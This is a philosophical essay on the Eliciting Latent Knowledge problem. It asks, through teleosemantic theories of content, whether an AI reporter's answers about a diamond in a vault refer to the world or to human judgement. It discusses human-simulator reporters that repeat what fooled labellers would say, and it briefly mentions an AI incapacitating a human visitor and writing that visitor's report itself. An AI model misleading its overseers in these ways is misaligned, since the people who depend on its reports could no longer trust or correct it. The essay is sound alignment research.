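The chain in the first premise fits the basic ELK setup, and sending someone into the vault would not obviously break it. Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits and writes a report as another kind of sensor, and they worry most about a case in which the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

The equation in the second premise is false as it stands. Suppose that labellers say "yes" in 1,000 training cases, and that the camera has fooled them in ten of these. A direct translator with an accurate predictor says "yes" 990 times and "no" ten times, and training penalises it for the ten. Given only that the human said "yes", the translator has a 1 per cent chance of a penalty. Given also that the diamond is gone, a penalty is certain. The diamond makes a difference because the loss depends on the reporter's answer as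 well as on the label, and a translator's answer varies with the diamond. The equation that does hold includes the answer:

P(loss | judgement, answer, diamond) = P(loss | judgement, answer).

If the human said "yes" and the reporter said "no", the reporter incurs a penalty wherever the diamond is.

On error-free data the original equation is trivially true. The judgement always matches whether the diamond is there, so P(loss | judgement, diamond) = P(loss | diamond) is also true, and the statistics of the training set don't favour the judgement over the diamond. The asymmetry between them is causal, because changing the labeller's mind during a training case would have changed the label, while swapping the diamond for a perfect fake would not.

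No swap like that happened in error-free training, so the argument depends on what would have happened as well as on what did. This is acceptable, because explanations by selection usually depend on both, including the explanation that hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping. But the thumping is a side effect of the pumping, while the diamond is a cause of the judgement, so the third premise needs a further reason to exclude the diamond.

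### Causes further back

Screening off can't be that reason, because it would remove almost every function in biology. The earlier text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of a gene that selection might have favoured in an antelope because it alters the animal's haemoglobin and so increases its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Being better nourished helps it resist disease, escape predators and attract mates, so it is more likely to survive and reproduce. Once the number of offspring is fixed, the oxygen and the pasture make no further difference to the spread of the gene. By the reasoning of the third premise, selection favoured the gene only for leaving offspring, and every other trait would have that same function.

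Neander herself holds that selection favoured the gene because of all these effects, since each was a step in how it succeeded. Training could similarly have retained a reporter because its reports agreed with the facts about the diamond, thereby agreed with the human judgement, and thereby matched the label.

### A child learning "dog"

Frog perception also seems to be a counterexample to the argument, but it is weaker than it looks. A fly affects the signal from a frog's eye only through the retina, so the pattern on the retina screens off the fly from the signal, yet few people conclude that the signal is about the retina. But the argument concerns the loss, and the frog's counterpart to low loss is fitness, not the signal. The fly affects the frog's fitness by being eaten as well as by being seen, while the diamond has no second way to affect the label.

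A child learning the word "dog" is a better comparison. Suppose a parent smiles when the child says "dog" and the parent thinks there is a dog. The dog affects the smile only because the parent sees it, so the parent's judgement screens off the dog just as the labeller's judgement screens off the diamond. If the parent mistakes a distant fox for a dog, the child gets a smile for calling it a dog. Even so, a child who has learned the word uses it to talk about dogs, not about the parent's opinions. So the fourth premise is false of children, and someone who thinks it is true of reporters needs to explain the difference.

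A possible explanation is that children have other dealings with dogs, which lick them, knock them over and occasionally bite. Being right about dogs helps children with all of this, whereas a reporter has only its labels to learn from.

Suppose a student never meets a patient and learns to read X-rays only from a teacher who marks each answer right or wrong. The teacher consistently mistakes one kind of shadow for a fracture, and the student picks up the habit. When the student then says "this rib is broken" about an intact rib, it seems clear that the student is making a false claim about the rib rather than a true claim about the teacher's judgement. But we may have this intuition because the student already spoke English and knew what ribs were before the course began. A reporter may not be able to borrow the meaning of its words in this way. The examples of the child and the student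 undermine the fourth premise as a general principle, but they don't establish that a reporter's answers are about the diamond.

### Nearer than the judgement

If the reports are not about the diamond, it is unclear why they should be about the judgement. A labeller who thinks "yes" but presses the key for "no" trains the reporter towards "no". The keystroke therefore screens off the judgement, and by the same reasoning the reports are about keystrokes. The argument can be repeated for the data file entry that records the keystroke, and then for the loss itself. At that point, each answer means only that this answer gets a low penalty. "Yes" and "no" would then mean the same thing, which can't be right.

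A defender of the argument might say that the reports are about the judgement rather than the recorded label because slips of the finger are rare and haphazard. This is sensible, but it no longer relies on screening off, and it may favour the diamond, since misjudgements are also rare in a good training set. A defender who disregards occasional slips needs a reason not to disregard occasional misjudgements too and conclude that the reports are about the diamond.

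Mistakes in the labels may give the defender a reason to say that the reports are about human judgement rather than what was judged. A convincing fake would fool most labellers in the same way, and a reporter can learn to reproduce a shared mistake, unlike slips, which have no pattern. In the two-weight example, even one mistaken label in a hundred was eventually enough for this to happen. If the data contain no mistakes, however, the reporter has no shared mistake to learn, and the defender no longer has this reason.

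### Why the labels form a pattern

The diamond also helps to explain why there is a pattern in the labels. The videos labelled "yes" may differ in their lighting, in where the diamond lies and in what the actuators did, but in all of them there is a diamond in the room, and the labellers say "yes" because they can see it. If they had answered at random, no reporter could have learned to predict their answers to new cases.

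However, the labels would have formed the same pattern if the vault had contained a glass replica from the start and nobody had noticed. The videos, the judgements and the loss could all have been the same. So the pattern requires an object that looks like a diamond, whether or not it is one.

A historical theory has an answer to this, because it takes into account what was actually in the vault. Many philosophers accept a similar view of the word "water", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In 1700 nobody could have told water from an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves the same but has a different chemical make-up, yet many philosophers think the word already referred only to H2O. Two reporters with identical weights could likewise mean different things if one learned from diamonds and the other from glass. This still doesn't settle whether the reports are about the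 diamond or the human judgement, because both were present in the actual history.

It matters to this argument which reporter training produced. A direct translator matched the labels by reporting correctly whether the diamond was in the room. It relied on the predictor's representation of the room, and the labellers happened to be right. If they had been wrong, its loss would have been higher. A human simulator matched the labels by predicting what the labellers would judge, and its loss would have been just as low if they had been wrong every time. Its accuracy about the diamond is a side effect of matching the labels, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood.

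The third premise therefore looks true of the simulator and false of the translator, at least if training retains circuits and not just dispositions to give certain answers.

### How far along the chain

Philosophers of perception face a similar choice between links in a causal chain, which they call the *distality problem*. A snake reflects light, the light makes a snake-shaped impression on the retina, and the impression causes a state in the brain. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks what makes the brain state about the snake rather than the impression. He distinguishes this from the dispute over the frog, in which everyone agrees that the signal is about the fly but disagrees about which of the fly's properties it represents. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that percepts represent external objects rather than light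 waves or retinal images. The difficulty is to find a theory that explains why. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that even the newer informational theories in cognitive science imply that mental states represent the wrong link in the chain.

The vault does not match the snake case perfectly, because the snake's chain ends in the representation while the diamond's ends in the loss, and the labeller's actual verdict is never an input to the reporter. But judgement content is about what a human *would* say on seeing the video, which depends on how convincing the video is. In the comparison, the diamond can therefore correspond to the snake, and the video's convincingness to the retinal impression.

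Neander starts with what selection favoured a perceptual system for responding to. Selection may have favoured responses to several links in the causal chain, since an eye that responds to a snake must also respond to the light from it. In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content is the link that the system responds to *by means of* responding to the others. The eye responds to the snake by responding to the light, not the other way round, so the state represents the snake.

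If a reporter watching live footage counts as a perceptual system, Neander's rule gives its answers world content, because the reporter responds to the diamond by responding to diamond-like footage. However, this assumes that training favoured responding to the diamond, and the screening-off argument is that training did not favour this.

A reporter that assesses an untried plan is harder to fit into the theory, because the diamond's position next week can't have caused an answer given today. Critics have made the same point about thoughts of tomorrow, which no tomorrow has ever caused. However, Neander offers her theory only for perception.

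Neander's rule may also pick out causes that are too distant. Garson recounts a thought experiment of Schulte's in which some insects turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads hunt the red ones because they need potassium. The rule seems to imply that the toad's state represents potassium-rich food, although Neander wants perceptual states to represent only surface properties such as colour. A similar problem arises in the vault case. If the diamond stays in the room exactly when the lock holds, then the reporter responds to the lock by responding to the diamond, and its "yes" may mean that the lock held.

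Schulte adds three conditions. A *constancy mechanism*, which gives the same output for very different sensory inputs, must produce the representation. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. No particular retinal image can then be the content, because many others would have produced the same state. The content must also be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the state's normal causes, which excludes long lists such as "this retinal image or that one or that one". Where several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one, so his toads represent red specks and not potassium.

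A good reporter would meet the constancy condition, since it would give the same "yes" to the same diamond in bright and dim light. That excludes any particular arrangement of pixels as the content, but not convincingness, because a human viewer also ignores changes in lighting. The choice then depends on how natural convincingness is. Convincing videos can show real diamonds, glass fakes or painted screens, or come from doctored feeds, and they have little in common except their effect on people. The diamond therefore seems the more natural candidate, which gives the report world content. But if convincingness is just as natural, perhaps because the predictor represents it with a single variable, Schulte's preference for the immediate cause leads to judgement content.

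Garson finds the naturalness condition ad hoc and prefers an older solution of Dretske's. On this solution, if a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell, there is no fixed list of stimuli for its state to represent. Only the snake stays the same as the list grows. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves a complete list. A reporter's list is complete even sooner, when the trainers stop updating its weights. Garson replies that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat learns to use, and that no mechanism in the rat has the function of responding to the stimuli on that finite list.

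Even if this reply works for the rat, it is less helpful for a reporter. Trainers could add scales, thermal cameras and other ways of detecting the diamond, and the reports would clearly not be about one kind of footage. But if a human reads all the instruments before choosing the label, human judgement, like the diamond, stays constant as instruments are added.

### Red flags among the snorf

Some philosophers think that a state can't be about something its owner is unable to detect. Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu are the standard example. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

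Pietroski thinks B obviously means that something is red. On Millikan's theory, however, it means that the area is free of snorf, because the absence of snorf made climbing the hill beneficial. Pietroski objects that if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one directly in front of it.

At first this seems to support the view that the reports are about human judgement. A human simulator relies on the video and can't tell a real diamond from a good enough fake, so crediting it with reports about diamonds seems as wrong as crediting the kimu with thoughts about snorf.

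But a direct translator is also like the kimu, and in its case the example supports the opposite conclusion. It detects the diamond, which was rewarded in training only because diamonds went together with human approval, as red went together with the absence of snorf. Given a convincing fake, it answers "no" and loses the approval, much as the kimu head for the red flag. Anyone who thinks that B is about red should think that the translator's answers are about the diamond. The screening-off argument considers only what was rewarded, so Pietroski's objection to Millikan's account of the kimu applies to it too.

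The intuition about the kimu is not decisive. Millikan accepts that B is about snorf and distinguishes the properties that a state represents from those that cause it. She says that a tortoise could not otherwise think that there is food in some direction, since it cannot see nutritional value. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Others reply that wanting to see something red is reason enough. Neander's theory supports Pietroski's reading, because the kimu never had any sensitivity to snorf for selection to favour. If Millikan is right about the tortoise, a simulator's inability to spot a fake diamond does not prevent it from making reports about diamonds.

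### Two contents at once

Perhaps nothing in an error-free history decides between world content and judgement content. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that teleosemanticists can accept such a result. A theory leaves a representation's content indeterminate if the representation meets the theory's conditions for two or more contents. Bergman illustrates this with a crude theory on which a thought means any fact that helped to cause it. The causes of his thought that his mother is tall include her height of 180 centimetres and his visit to his parents for Christmas, so the theory allows both as its content. But an indeterminate representation can't mean just anything. On the same theory, his thought can't mean that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, because that fact played no part in causing it.

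A reporter's "yes" would then have two candidate meanings, one about the world and one about human judgement. Which one is correct matters only when appearances mislead, and in those cases the report is neither simply true nor simply false.

Bergman thinks a theory of content should account for three things people expect content to do: set a standard a representation can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour the representation leads to, and pick out a condition the representation carries information about. He argues that indeterminate versions of teleosemantics have no particular difficulty with any of these. This is plausible for a frog, since little depends on whether its signal means food or a small dark shape. It is less satisfactory for a reporter, because its reports would lack a standard of correctness in the fooled-camera case, which the evaluators most need the reporter to get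 right.

The content of the reports could become determinate if training included cases in which the human viewer was wrong about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues say that it would help to have ground-truth labels, which follow what really happened even when a viewer would be fooled. A reporter selected for matching such labels could not have been selected for agreeing with the viewer. Labels that repeated the viewer's mistakes would be evidence that the reports are about human judgement, although one could still describe those labels as rewarding a failure to report correctly on the diamond.

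But the screening-off argument, as it stands, applies even to ground-truth labels. If the labels came from a scale under the pedestal, the diamond would make no further difference to the loss once the scale's reading was fixed, so by this argument the reports would be about the scale. To say they are about the diamond, we also need a reason to choose a cause further back than the scale. Neander's means-end rule would supply one, if it applies to reporters at all. Millikan instead ties a sign's meaning to the success of whatever uses it, and a user of the reports might have succeeded only when there was a diamond in the room.

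## Millikan: the users of a report and the words it borrows

In Ruth Millikan's theory, the meaning of a sign depends on what its users need it to match. Millikan developed the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), which covers words as well as biological devices. "Biosemantics" (1989) states it more briefly and concentrates on the users. The theory applies to a reporter's answer in two ways. Something may act on the answer, and the answer consists of English words that people were using long before anyone trained a reporter.

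### What a bee's dance has to match

A honey bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance's angle and shape guide how far and in what direction other workers fly. As Millikan (2014) explains in *The Language–Thought Partnership*, the dance's successive functions are to stimulate the watching bees' nerves, make them fly a certain way, get them to the flowers and so help feed the larvae. The dance is a representation because of how it performs these functions. Having functions is not enough, since the heart has the function of pumping blood but is not a representation. Workers that follow the dance reach nectar only if it matches the nectar's location by a certain rule, under which differences between possible dances correspond to differences between possible locations. This rule gives each dance a truth condition.

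The producer is the mechanism that makes the dance, and the consumer is the mechanism in the watching bee that responds to it. *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (Jacob, 2015) describes the two as cooperative devices that evolved together, so that each depends on the other to do its job. The consumer may be another animal, such as a beaver that dives for cover when another beaver splashes its tail, or it may be another part of the same animal, or even the same system a moment later.

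Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". A Normal explanation describes how a mechanism did its job on the past occasions that account for its survival. Most blinks may be responses to objects that would never have hit the eye, but the Normal explanation of blinking includes only the objects that would have. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains that the "most proximate" Normal explanation is the least detailed one that still shows how the mechanism succeeded, while others add where the necessary conditions usually came from. For the worker bees, the most proximate explanation includes the match between dance and nectar, and a less proximate one adds that the dancer had visited the flowers.

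To find a sign's content on Millikan's theory, one first identifies its consumer and the effect that explains why consumers of that kind still exist. One then looks at past occasions when a consumer used the sign to produce that effect, and asks what the sign had to correspond to for this to work. The answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sign's Normal mapping condition, is the content. In "Biosemantics", Millikan maintains that how a sign is produced is irrelevant to its content. A direct translator and a human simulator with the same consumers would therefore seem to make reports with the same content.

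Critics ask whether this procedure puts too much into the content. A frog gets no benefit from a fly without oxygen and gravity, but its signal surely doesn't mean "food, with oxygen and gravity". Millikan can reply that a content includes only conditions that vary with the sign according to the mapping rule, whereas oxygen and gravity are there whatever the frog sees. Another critic points out that a fly does the frog no good if it carries an infection or if a crow is standing nearby, so the signal might mean something absurdly specific. Similarly, a reporter's "yes" does the owner little good if thieves are waiting outside. But if the owner is the consumer, the diamond's presence is still a necessary condition however many others one adds, so this objection doesn't support judgement content.

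### How a new answer gets a function

A bee's dance may have an angle that no bee has danced before, and a reporter may answer a question about a plan that nobody has tried. Millikan explains how such new signs can have functions by starting with functions that involve a relation. In an example that Roloff takes from her, the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin has the *relational* function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon is on a mottled leaf, the leaf is the "adaptor", and the mechanism has the *adapted* function of producing that particular mottling. The mottling itself has the *derived* function of hiding the chameleon from predators, even if no chameleon has ever looked like that before.

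Garson objects that derived functions are a cumbersome addition to the theory, and that they can't explain thoughts about something as new as communism. Roloff replies that an adapted function is just a relational function with the situation filled in. Some relational functions are also very flexible. For example, the mechanisms that form concepts might have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across, including democracy.

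The table applies the scheme to the bee, then to a reporter in the fooled-camera case under two hypotheses about the reporter's relational function.

| | Honey bee | Reporter whose function is to match the room | Reporter whose function is to match a viewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational function | Produce a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location | Produce an answer that corresponds to whether the diamond is there | Produce an answer that corresponds to what a viewer would judge |
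| Adaptor | Flowers to the south-east | An empty pedestal | A convincing video |
| Adapted function | Produce the dance for south-east | Answer "no" | Answer "yes" |
| Derived function of the sign | Make the workers fly south-east | Get its user to act in a way that suits an empty pedestal | Get its user to act in a way that suits a convinced viewer |

The scheme also allows for error. According to Roloff, Millikan counts something as an adapted device even if the process that made it only approximates a Normal explanation. Otherwise a false belief would not have the function of a belief. So a mistaken "yes" can have the same kind of function as a correct one. But the scheme takes the relational function as given, and it doesn't determine which of the two hypotheses about the reporter is right. On Millikan's theory, that depends on the consumer.

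### Why the scorer is not a user

Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* is an informal post about whether a person who formed by chance would have meaningful thoughts. A reader pointed out in a comment that in regular teleosemantics, the consumer of a representation, meaning whatever uses it, appears in the history of selection. The relevant users of a reporter's answers are therefore those that used them during the reporter's training, or while people were deciding which reporters to keep.

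During training, the scorer compares every answer with the label and returns a penalty. It can still count as a consumer despite its simplicity, since Millikan doesn't seem to require consumers to be cognitive systems. Suppose it is a consumer whose job is to return a low penalty, which it does when the answer matches the label. The most proximate explanation of its past successes mentions only the label, while less proximate ones go back to the labeller's judgement and the diamond. If the most proximate explanation determines content, "yes" means that the label is "yes". Nobody supplies labels after training, so in new cases "yes" would most naturally mean that a human labeller *would* say "yes", which is judgement content.

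However, the scorer's job is to return a high penalty for a mismatch as reliably as a low one for a match, because the high penalties improve the reporter. Similarly, a teacher who marks a wrong answer wrong has marked it properly. The worker bees, in contrast, fail to find nectar if the dance is wrong. Since the scorer can do its job whatever the reporter's answers correspond to, its success does not give those answers a truth condition.

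The reporter and the scorer also cooperate little. Bees' dances and the responses to them evolved together, whereas the scorer applies the same rule throughout training. For bees, the scorer's nearest counterpart is natural selection, which favoured some dances and responses over others but is not the consumer of the dances.

The scorer can still help give answers a function. Millikan describes training a person to blink more often by smiling after each blink, without the person noticing. The learned blinking has a function the person is unaware of, presumably to bring about the smiles, but a blink is not a claim that a smile is coming. Likewise, a reporter's answers could have the function of matching the labels without meaning that they match the labels.

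The network's later layers use what its earlier layers produce, and the two develop together. This makes the later layers more plausible consumers, but they consume activation patterns, not the printed answer. In training, they succeeded when the final output matched the label. On error-free data, a pattern that corresponded to the diamond would have worked as well as one that corresponded to the viewer's verdict.

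### People and planners that act on the answer

An evaluator who reads "the diamond is in the room" and then approves a plan is much more like a worker bee. If the evaluator aims to keep the diamond safe, approving the plan achieves this only when the diamond is still there. A report with judgement content would be of little use to the evaluator, who can watch the predicted video and form a judgement without help. So the evaluator's successes seem to give the report world content.

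In the basic ELK proposal, however, evaluators might not rely on the reporter until after training, and that later use can't explain why training shaped the reporter as it did. But engineers rarely train one system and stop. They might try out several reporters, have people act on the answers, keep the reporter that served those people best, and install copies of it elsewhere. Millikan says that an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items and exists because of what those items did. An installed copy of a reporter could literally satisfy this condition, even if the original network in training did not.

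Engineers may also keep a reporter merely because the evaluators seemed satisfied. A human simulator might do very well by that standard, since its answers agree with what people think when they watch the video. This favours judgement content if one asks only why the engineers kept the reporter. But Millikan looks at the report's consumers, here the evaluators, and their habit of believing what they read has a much longer history of its own. If people kept that habit because it often gave them true beliefs, the report still has world content. The case is less clear for an engineer who reads the answers only to see how well they match the labels, because "yes" is then useful when it matches the label, wherever the diamond is.

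The planner might also be a consumer, since it keeps a plan if the reporter answers "yes" and discards it if the reporter answers "no". Each "yes" is both a description of the outcome and an instruction to go ahead. Millikan calls signs with this double role "pushmi-pullyu representations", and the bee's dance is one of them. But the content of "yes" depends on the planner's function.

If people wrote the planner by hand, its function comes from them, since on Millikan's definition an artefact has whatever functions its makers intended. The owner wants the planner to keep the diamond in the vault, and finding plans that people rate highly is a means to that end. Similarly, a driver turns a car key to start the car, and turning it also has the function of sending current through wires the driver may know nothing about. A bee's dance stimulates other bees' nerves whether or not there is any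 nectar, but Millikan derives its content from the correspondence the dance needs to lead them to nectar. By the same reasoning, the planner's "yes" has world content, because the planner achieves its final purpose only if the diamond stays in the vault.

If engineers instead trained the planner on human ratings of videos, those ratings alone may explain why it treats "yes" as a reason to keep a plan. A "yes" that corresponded to a convincing video would have been enough for this planner, so judgement content becomes the better reading. The screening-off argument then applies to the planner instead of the reporter, and it requires the same further reason for stopping the explanation at the rating instead of tracing it back to the diamond. Training either the planner or the reporter on the results of acting on a report would change this selection history.

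### The history of the sentence

All the candidates so far belong to the history of a particular AI system. The words the system prints have their own history, in which people were the producers and consumers. Millikan calls the function that keeps a form of public language in use its *stabilising function*. Speakers keep using a form, and hearers keep responding to it in a certain way, because doing so serves each group's purposes often enough. The function of an indicative sentence is roughly to produce true beliefs in hearers, and that of a question is to elicit a true answer.

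Few people may ever have said "the diamond is in the room", but its words and grammar are old. Hearers generally benefited from believing sentences of this kind when the sentences corresponded to the world by the rules of English. Those rules map this sentence onto a diamond's being in the room. The same applies to "yes" in reply to "Is the diamond in the room?". So if the reporter's printed answer belongs to this practice, it has world content regardless of how the reporter was trained. Grindrod recommended this kind of theory for the outputs of language models.

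Like the vervets' eagle call, a sentence can keep its function even if it often fails to perform it. Millikan compares this to a child who may go on teasing for things even if the parents give in only very occasionally. A simulator's false reports therefore wouldn't change what the sentence means, any more than people's mistakes about diamonds do.

The speaker doesn't need to understand the function either. When a child says "More juice!", one function of the utterance may be to make the hearer believe that the child wants juice, even if the child has no concept of belief or desire. By the same reasoning, a reporter's printed sentence can have its usual function even if the reporter has no concept of a diamond. A speaker also doesn't need to be able to recognise a diamond. Millikan points out that people have many concepts of things they can recognise only through what others say.

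Jacob reports that Origgi and Sperber object to Millikan's claim that indicative sentences have the function of producing beliefs. They think the function must lie earlier, in the hearer's understanding, because people often understand a sentence without believing it. An evaluator who knows that the reporter is a simulator might understand its report in this way. Jacob suggests that Millikan could reply that a function can go unfulfilled, so an utterance that fails to convince its hearer can still have the function of convincing. The dispute makes little difference to the content of the report, because an evaluator who doesn't believe it still understands it to mean that there is a diamond in the room.

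### Lies, wires and hoses

Demski prefers a version of teleosemantics on which a thing means what something has optimised it to reflect. Lies are a difficulty for this view. If he lies that the sun is green today, he has not optimised his sentence to match the sun, but it still means that the sun is green today. He answers by looking at how a whole society keeps its words meaningful, partly through norms against lying and misusing words. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, someone will correct him. Demski would mean a hose even though the word "wire" does not, because the more powerful social process works against the correspondence he is trying to set up.

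This fits the reporter well. If good fakes consistently fool the labellers, gradient descent makes the reporter's "the diamond is in the room" correspond to whatever looks convincing on video, while English speakers in general keep the sentence corresponding to diamonds. In Demski's terms, one could say that the reporter means that the video is convincing, even though its sentence doesn't mean that. His explanation also allows a simulator's report to be false without being a lie, because a liar must know the truth and choose to misstate it.

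A weakness of the comparison is that others can see the hose and correct someone who calls it a wire, while nobody is in a position to correct the reporter in the fooled-camera case. Millikan's account handles this case better because it requires only enough successful uses to keep the practice going, even if some mistakes go unnoticed.

This presumably has a limit. If simulators produced most of the sentences people read about the contents of vaults, readers who believed those sentences would sometimes lose their diamonds. Readers might then stop believing them, or keep using them only as evidence that the footage looks good. In the second case, the sentences could acquire a new stabilising function among people who guard vaults, and their judgement content would then come from public language itself. The old meaning is secure only while enough speakers and hearers still use the sentences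 to exchange information about the diamonds.

Demski also considers explaining a lie by what the liar is trying to make the listener think. He worries that the listener's thought would then get its meaning from what it communicates to a later thought, and so on without end. Millikan's theory also gives an important role to the hearer's belief, but she defines the content of thought independently of language. A belief gets its content from what it must correspond to for the systems that use it to do their jobs, and some of those jobs end in behaviour, such as finding one's way home.

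### Copying a use

The argument from public language assumes that the reporter takes part in the practice and doesn't merely print sentences that look like English. On Millikan's account, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, and the precedent is largely a historical accident. Jacob stresses that each speaker and hearer pass on to the next pair the *use* of a form in a particular context. A single form, such as the word "clear", may belong to several families of uses, and the hearer has to work out which one applies.

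Precedent does explain what the reporter prints. Its training labels came from people who answered in English, and if they had answered in French, it would have learned to print French words. These people chose "diamond" because the word had worked for others who wanted to talk about diamonds, so its past success is part of the reason the reporter prints it. The reporter also learned to give its answers in reply to questions, much as English speakers do.

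A convention of language consists of speakers who say something and hearers who respond in the usual way. Training included only the speaker's half, since no hearer believed the reporter's answers and the scorer merely compared them with labels. It still seems too strong to conclude that the reporter learned a trick with the shapes of English sentences, at least once evaluators start asking it questions and believing the answers. A student who has practised English only with marked exercises is still speaking English on the first day abroad. The student may have learned some of the words elsewhere, but each utterance now has a speaker and a hearer in their conventional roles.

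In a simpler design, the reporter outputs only a 1 or a 0, and an engineer writes a program that displays "The diamond is in the room" for every 1. The displayed sentence is English because someone chose its words for people to read, just as someone chose the words of a recorded fire alarm for people to hear. The number 1 has no such history in English, so any content it has must come from what the engineer intended it for or from whatever uses it.

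Jacob's point about context also makes the wording of the labellers' instructions important. If the trainers asked them, "Is the diamond in the room?", their "yes" was a claim about the room, and so is the "yes" of a reporter that reproduces this use. If the trainers instead asked, "Judging only by the video, does it look as if the diamond is there?", the same "yes" belongs to a different family of uses and is a claim about appearances. Evaluators who later put the first question to a reporter trained on answers to the second may be giving its words a use that the labellers' words never had. The two sets of labels could be identical, so reporters trained on them could have exactly the same weights.

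### One answer with two contents

Millikan holds that a single use of a sentence can have two functions, which may conflict. One is the sentence's stabilising function, roughly its literal meaning. The other comes from the speaker's purpose. This purpose need not be conscious, so the effect for which training selected the reporter's answers might count as one.

A reporter could get another function from its training besides matching the labels, because as an artefact it also has the function that its makers intended. If they wanted it to tell them about the room, then its function is to do so, and a human simulator is like Millikan's example of a defective can opener, whose function is to open cans although it can't open any. If an engineer had produced the same weights only to win a prize for the lowest loss, the weights would have a different function.

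A dispute about drugs raises a similar question about wrong labels. Normally, the brain releases dopamine when behaviour has a biologically rewarding outcome, and the dopamine strengthens the neural connections behind that behaviour. Drugs such as nicotine cause the release without the outcome. As Roloff reports, Garson and Papineau think that the strengthened connections acquire the function of making the person seek the drug, and that this function does not derive from the normal operation of the conditioning system. Roloff argues that these connections have derived functions too, because the process that strengthened them still approximates a Normal explanation. The strengthening mechanism still works, and only the circumstances that trigger it are abnormal.

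A good fake may likewise deceive a labeller who has nothing wrong with their eyes or judgement. By analogy with Garson and Papineau's view, training on that labeller's answers could give the reporter the function of getting approval. By analogy with Roloff's, the reporter could also have functions derived from the purpose of the labelling procedure, which the trainers set up to encourage true reports. Roloff does not reject the sort of function Garson and Papineau propose, so a reporter could have both kinds.

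An expression can have a second function without having a second content. A liar's purpose is to deceive, but that purpose is not part of the lie's truth condition. Similarly, if only the scorer responded to the answers in training, a simulator's printed "yes" is about the world because it is an English word, and it has the separate function of matching a label. In the fooled-camera case, the "yes" is false even though it performs the function it was selected for in training.

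The answer can have two contents only if each history includes a consumer that needed it to match something. Suppose engineers trained a planner together with the reporter on human ratings of videos, and the planner goes ahead whenever the reporter prints "yes". Evaluators read the same "yes" as an answer to their question about the diamond. If the ratings explain why the planner responds as it does, then a simulator's "yes" in the fooled-camera case is true as a signal to the planner and false as an answer to the evaluators. In practice, the planner would probably read a number from inside the network, while the evaluators would read a word on a screen. These are separate vehicles, so a difference in their content would not be puzzling. One vehicle would have both contents only if the planner and the evaluators used the same output.

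## Papineau: the condition under which acting on a report succeeds

David Papineau, like Millikan, works out what a state means from what its user does with it, but he starts with what the user wants. On his theory, a belief's content is the condition under which acting on the belief gets people what they want. He first published the theory in *Representation and explanation* (1984) and gave a fuller version in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). A reporter doesn't obviously want anything, so the goal has to come from somewhere else, and different goals give its reports different contents.

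### Ice cream in the fridge

Papineau started from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between perception and behaviour. Functionalism can explain why someone walks to the fridge, because a belief and a desire cause them to go there. But the two states would cause the same behaviour even if neither represented anything. For Papineau, truth matters in explaining why the person came back with ice cream.

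Desires come first in his theory because they have results of their own. A desire for ice cream tends to lead to eating ice cream. The belief that there is ice cream in the fridge has no such result, since it sends one person to the kitchen and keeps a dieter out of it. Papineau therefore defines the two kinds of content in this order:

- A desire's content is the result for which selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form it.
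- A belief's content is the circumstance in which actions based on it would satisfy the desires behind them.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau applies this to someone who wants ice cream and goes to the fridge. The trip will succeed if there is ice cream in the fridge, so that is what the person believes. Even if they are forgetful and believe it only because of what was in the fridge last week, the belief has the same content, because content depends on what would make the action succeed and not on what caused the belief.

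A desire usually has a series of useful results. Sex leads to conception and then to children, and evolution would not have favoured the desire for sex without them. To pick out one result as the content, Papineau borrows a test from Neander, which is to identify which part has failed when a result doesn't occur. If the heart stops pumping, no oxygen reaches the muscles, but the lungs may be working perfectly, because their specific function is only to put oxygen into the blood. Similarly, the desire for sex has done its part once sex occurs, even if no child follows.

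### Whose goal sets the standard

Papineau's more general schema doesn't require desires. A consumer responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end *E*. *R* then represents *C*, the condition that ensures that *B* brings about *E*. Papineau has not applied this to a reporter, but one can fill in the schema in several ways:

| Source of the goal | Behaviour (*B*) | End (*E*) | What success requires (*C*) | Content |
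|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An internal state makes the reporter print "yes" | A low loss | A human shown the video would say "yes" | Judgement content |
| The owner | The printed "yes" leads the owner to approve a plan | Keeping the diamond | The diamond is in the room | World content |
| A contractor | The printed "yes" leads the contractor to submit a plan | Payment from a reviewer who sees only the video | The reviewer would judge that the diamond is in the room | Judgement content |

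The contractor example is meant to show that having a human user doesn't guarantee that a report's content is about the world. The goal of a low loss gives content to a state inside the network, while the owner's goal gives content to the printed word, so one could accept both attributions without contradiction.

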